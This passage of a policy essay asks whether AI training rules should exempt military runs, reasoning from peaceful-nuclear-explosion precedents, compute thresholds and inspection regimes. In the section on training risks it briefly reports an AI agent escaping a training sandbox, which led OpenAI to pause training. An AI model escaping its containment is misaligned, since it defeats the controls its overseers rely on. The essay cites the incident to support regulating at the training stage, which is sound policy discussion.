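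Whether a rule exempts peaceful or military uses matters less than one might expect. A PNE gave its owner knowledge about weapons even if the owner wanted only gas. Likewise, a model trained for an air force can be as capable of helping attackers break into computers as one trained for the public, and thieves could steal the weights of either. The type of exemption does affect who can abuse it. Any government could have called an explosion peaceful, but only governments and their suppliers can plausibly call a training run military. That narrows the loophole, but it still covers organisations with a lot of money and the legal power to keep their work secret.

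The second premise holds for the largest general models but not for small specialised ones, such as those that guide drones. This exception is less of a problem because compute thresholds do not cover small models.

A legislator might try exempting particular places instead of purposes, since anyone can check whether a data centre belongs to the defence ministry, even if nobody can check what a model is for. The 1990 protocol to the PNE Treaty also classified explosions by location, but it kept the same limit for a single explosion everywhere, so neither government gained by moving one. If military data centres were exempt from AI rules, a government could avoid those rules by moving a training run to one.

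### Critics and defenders of the nuclear analogy

Debates about comparing AI with nuclear technology usually focus on reactors and bombs. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University, one of the comparison's more careful defenders, argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that frontier training can be monitored because it depends on large, visible and expensive infrastructure. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three. He proposes an international agency modelled on the IAEA and a chip agreement modelled on the NPT, under which only countries the agency had certified could import the best chips.

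Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies could carry out frontier training runs together and share the benefits. This resembles the bargain in Article V, which India rejected. The promise to share benefits would be easier to keep for AI, because companies already sell access to their models across borders. But access would not satisfy a government that wanted to build the models itself.

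Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the London think tank Chatham House rejected the comparison in 2023. They argued that nuclear inspection works because uranium and plutonium are physical materials that inspectors can trace and measure, and that AI has no real equivalent. Belfield would answer that chips are the equivalent. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected on different grounds in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that trying to stop the spread of AI would fail because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of reaching a given ability keeps falling. They would rather strengthen society's defences against misuse.

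Belfield partly accepts this, writing that his scenarios would be much less compelling if adding compute stopped improving models, if algorithms became significantly more efficient, or if developers could spread a large training run over many sites. The figures on algorithmic progress below suggest that the second condition is already a problem.

These disputes mainly concern the fourth and fifth premises. Someone can reject an IAEA for AI as unworkable and still think a law on testing models should cover the army's models too.

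### Whether training is the dangerous step

Unlike a nuclear explosion, which releases its energy at once, a training run harms nobody by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model, because whether an output is harmful depends on context that the model lacks. For example, a model can be used to write a persuasive email without any information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. If they are right, regulators should concentrate on how people use models, because purpose is much easier to see there.

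The parallel with PNEs holds despite this objection. Most Soviet explosions in salt or deep rock harmed nobody directly either. Other governments cared about what the country responsible could do afterwards, and the test ban forbids a step towards better weapons but does not restrict the use of existing ones.

There are also practical reasons to regulate at the training stage. Belfield notes that developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, by which time someone may have stolen it. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous model exists, governments need more invasive measures, because they have to control how people run it as well as how they train it. Some risks arise during training itself. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, the closed environment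 meant to contain it. Such an escape would be just as dangerous in a military laboratory.

Governments would still need rules on use, and those rules have to depend on purpose or context. A law on training cannot settle whether the police may scan faces in a crowd or whether a military officer must approve each target.

A better objection is that training an AI model resembles enriching uranium more than exploding a bomb. Both turn a raw input into a product that most governments want and that has many uses, most of them harmless. States settled on regulating enrichment by purpose, with inspections.

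The comparison with nuclear power is right about value but less convincing about what the owner ends up holding. Power-station fuel can't be used in a bomb without much more enrichment. General-purpose AI has no equivalent of that fuel, because a hospital and an air force may both want the most capable general model available. Copying a model's weights also leaves the original in place, so a stock check would not reveal it. A fair comparison would involve power stations that ran best on bomb-grade uranium that anybody could duplicate. Governments would probably still have allowed them, but would have included the army's copy in the inventory.

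However, a state cannot destroy a city with a frontier model, and what it can do with one depends on its other equipment and skills. The third premise is stronger for AI than it was for PNEs in one way, since an exempt run produces the disputed abilities themselves and not just knowledge about them. But those abilities have so far been less destructive than a nuclear weapon, which weakens the premise.

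### A measure that goes out of date

An explosion is a discrete event, and except for very small experiments, everyone agrees on whether one has taken place, but training compute is continuous and has no natural dividing line. Even its supporters use it as a substitute for risk, which they cannot measure directly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls compute thresholds a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy for AI risk". It favors compute over tests of dangerous abilities as the main trigger, because such tests miss dangers nobody has thought of and compute can be counted before training starts.

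The substitute gets worse with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year:

compute needed after t years = compute needed now / 3ᵗ

An ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10²³ after three years, well under the EU's threshold. One that takes 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to the proposed treaty's limit of 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own, according to the same researchers.

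This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, agrees that a cap on compute alone would not pause progress, even one below what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work well.

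Supporters disagree about which way a threshold should move. Belfield expects it to rise, so that it always covers the few largest runs and spares smaller companies. If the aim is to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. The EU has not clearly chosen either direction. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect "the state of the art", which could mean raising or lowering it.

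Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts meet regularly and adjust the threshold whenever a new model matches the previous best on a broad set of tests with less compute. That could work within one legal system, where officials can act quickly. It would be much harder under a treaty, given that the parties to the NPT have never amended it, even to remove Article V.

Perplexity would solve part of the problem, because it measures the result of pretraining instead of the effort. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes it as one of several candidate measures and quotes a commenter who thinks it is much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Kaplan's objections would apply to perplexity, however.

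Weak measures are a good reason to doubt compute thresholds, but they do not favour a military exemption. A purpose-based law must also define which models it covers, and if it defines them by compute, its threshold goes out of date just as fast. The exemption only adds a second uncertain test. The fourth premise therefore holds for now, while the largest training runs still need thousands of chips in one place, but it may not hold for long.

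### Military secrets

Governments are unlikely to let foreigners inspect their military AI. They rarely allow such inspections for other weapons. Even to verify the size of a training run, inspectors might need details that reveal how a country organises its secret work.

The precedent is only modestly encouraging, since nobody ever used the PNE Treaty's inspection rules at a peaceful explosion. Finke observes that states accepted the IAEA's inspectors partly because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. In designing an AI agreement, he ranks preserving sovereignty above verifiability, since a government that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. On that view, leaders will not accept foreign inspection of military runs until they fear AI much more than they have so far.

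People who make this objection often overlook domestic oversight. A law can require a defence ministry to test its models and report the results to security-cleared officials of its own country. In 1988 the US Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that oversees safety at the plants and laboratories that make American nuclear weapons. The board can examine classified work without publishing it. It is weaker than a civilian regulator because the energy secretary may reject its recommendations, but it shows that secrecy does not rule out outside oversight.

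### What a wider rule would cost

Almost nobody still wanted peaceful nuclear explosions by 1996, whereas frontier AI already has commercial and military customers who depend on it, and its developers expect it to speed up science and medicine. In this respect, the precedent gives very weak support to a ban on AI.

But the fifth premise depends on the value of the exemption, which is not always the same as the value of the technology. The two are the same under a total ban, so an oil ministry that lost its exemption in 1996 lost nuclear explosions altogether. Under a law that requires testing and reports, an army that lost its exemption would keep its models but have to test them, report the results and protect the weights. It has good reason to do most of this anyway, since a model that fails unpredictably or leaks to an enemy is a poor weapon. Belfield expects the cost of complying with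 such rules to be a small fraction of the cost of development, and only a few organisations train frontier models, once or twice a year each.

Some drawbacks would remain. Testing takes time, and an army at war may not want to wait for a regulator. Reporting creates new documents that spies could steal. Legislators who have to write one rule for everybody may also weaken it so that the army will accept it. The test ban faced the same risk while the nuclear powers were pressing to keep small explosions permitted.

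### A ban, inspections or an end to the exemption

At least three policies are compatible with the claim that nobody can tell military AI from civilian AI, but advocates often go straight from that claim to whichever policy they prefer.

| Policy | Closest nuclear precedent | What it needs beyond the difficulty of telling purposes apart |
|---|---|---|
| Ban every large run | The 1996 test ban | Evidence that the danger outweighs the whole value of new frontier models |
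| Open every large run to international inspection | The 1976 PNE Treaty and IAEA safeguards | A way to check military runs without exposing secrets |
| Apply existing domestic rules to military runs | The words "or any other nuclear explosion", added in 1963 | A national regulator with security clearance |

The history of PNEs gives the least support to a ban, and Scher and colleagues do not base their case on it. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and they count the loss of beneficial AI among a ban's drawbacks. If they are right about the danger, a ban could be justified even if military and civilian runs were easy to tell apart, but the difficulty of telling them apart would not make a ban worthwhile if they are wrong.

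A ban on training would also need better provisions for ending or leaving it than the test ban has. The parties to the 1996 treaty could make PNEs almost impossible to revive because few governments expected to want them back, whereas many would want to resume training AI. Finke found that none of the arms-control and environmental agreements he reviewed specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. For AI he recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. He suggests four months' notice of withdrawal, about the time it took to build the fastest-constructed frontier data centre so far.

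International inspection has somewhat more support, because inspectors could measure training compute much as the PNE Treaty let them measure yield. But the treaty covered civilian projects outside the weapon test sites. A closer equivalent for AI would open large commercial runs to inspection but keep military runs closed, so their exemption would remain.

The precedent best supports ending the military exemption, at least for rules that apply to frontier models because of their size. The argument is that military and civilian purposes cannot be told apart and the danger is the same for both. It does not require showing that frontier AI is worthless or letting in foreign inspectors. It does assume that the existing rules are worth having, so someone who thinks the EU's duties for large models are pointless paperwork has no reason to extend them to the army.

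The EU could not easily make this change alone, because its treaties reserve national security to the member states. National parliaments could pass parallel laws requiring their defence ministries to assess any model above the threshold and report to a cleared authority. They could keep the existing exemption for weapons and targeting systems, because those raise questions of military law that testing the underlying model does not answer. In the United States, Congress would have to act, because California and New York cannot regulate the federal government's own training runs.
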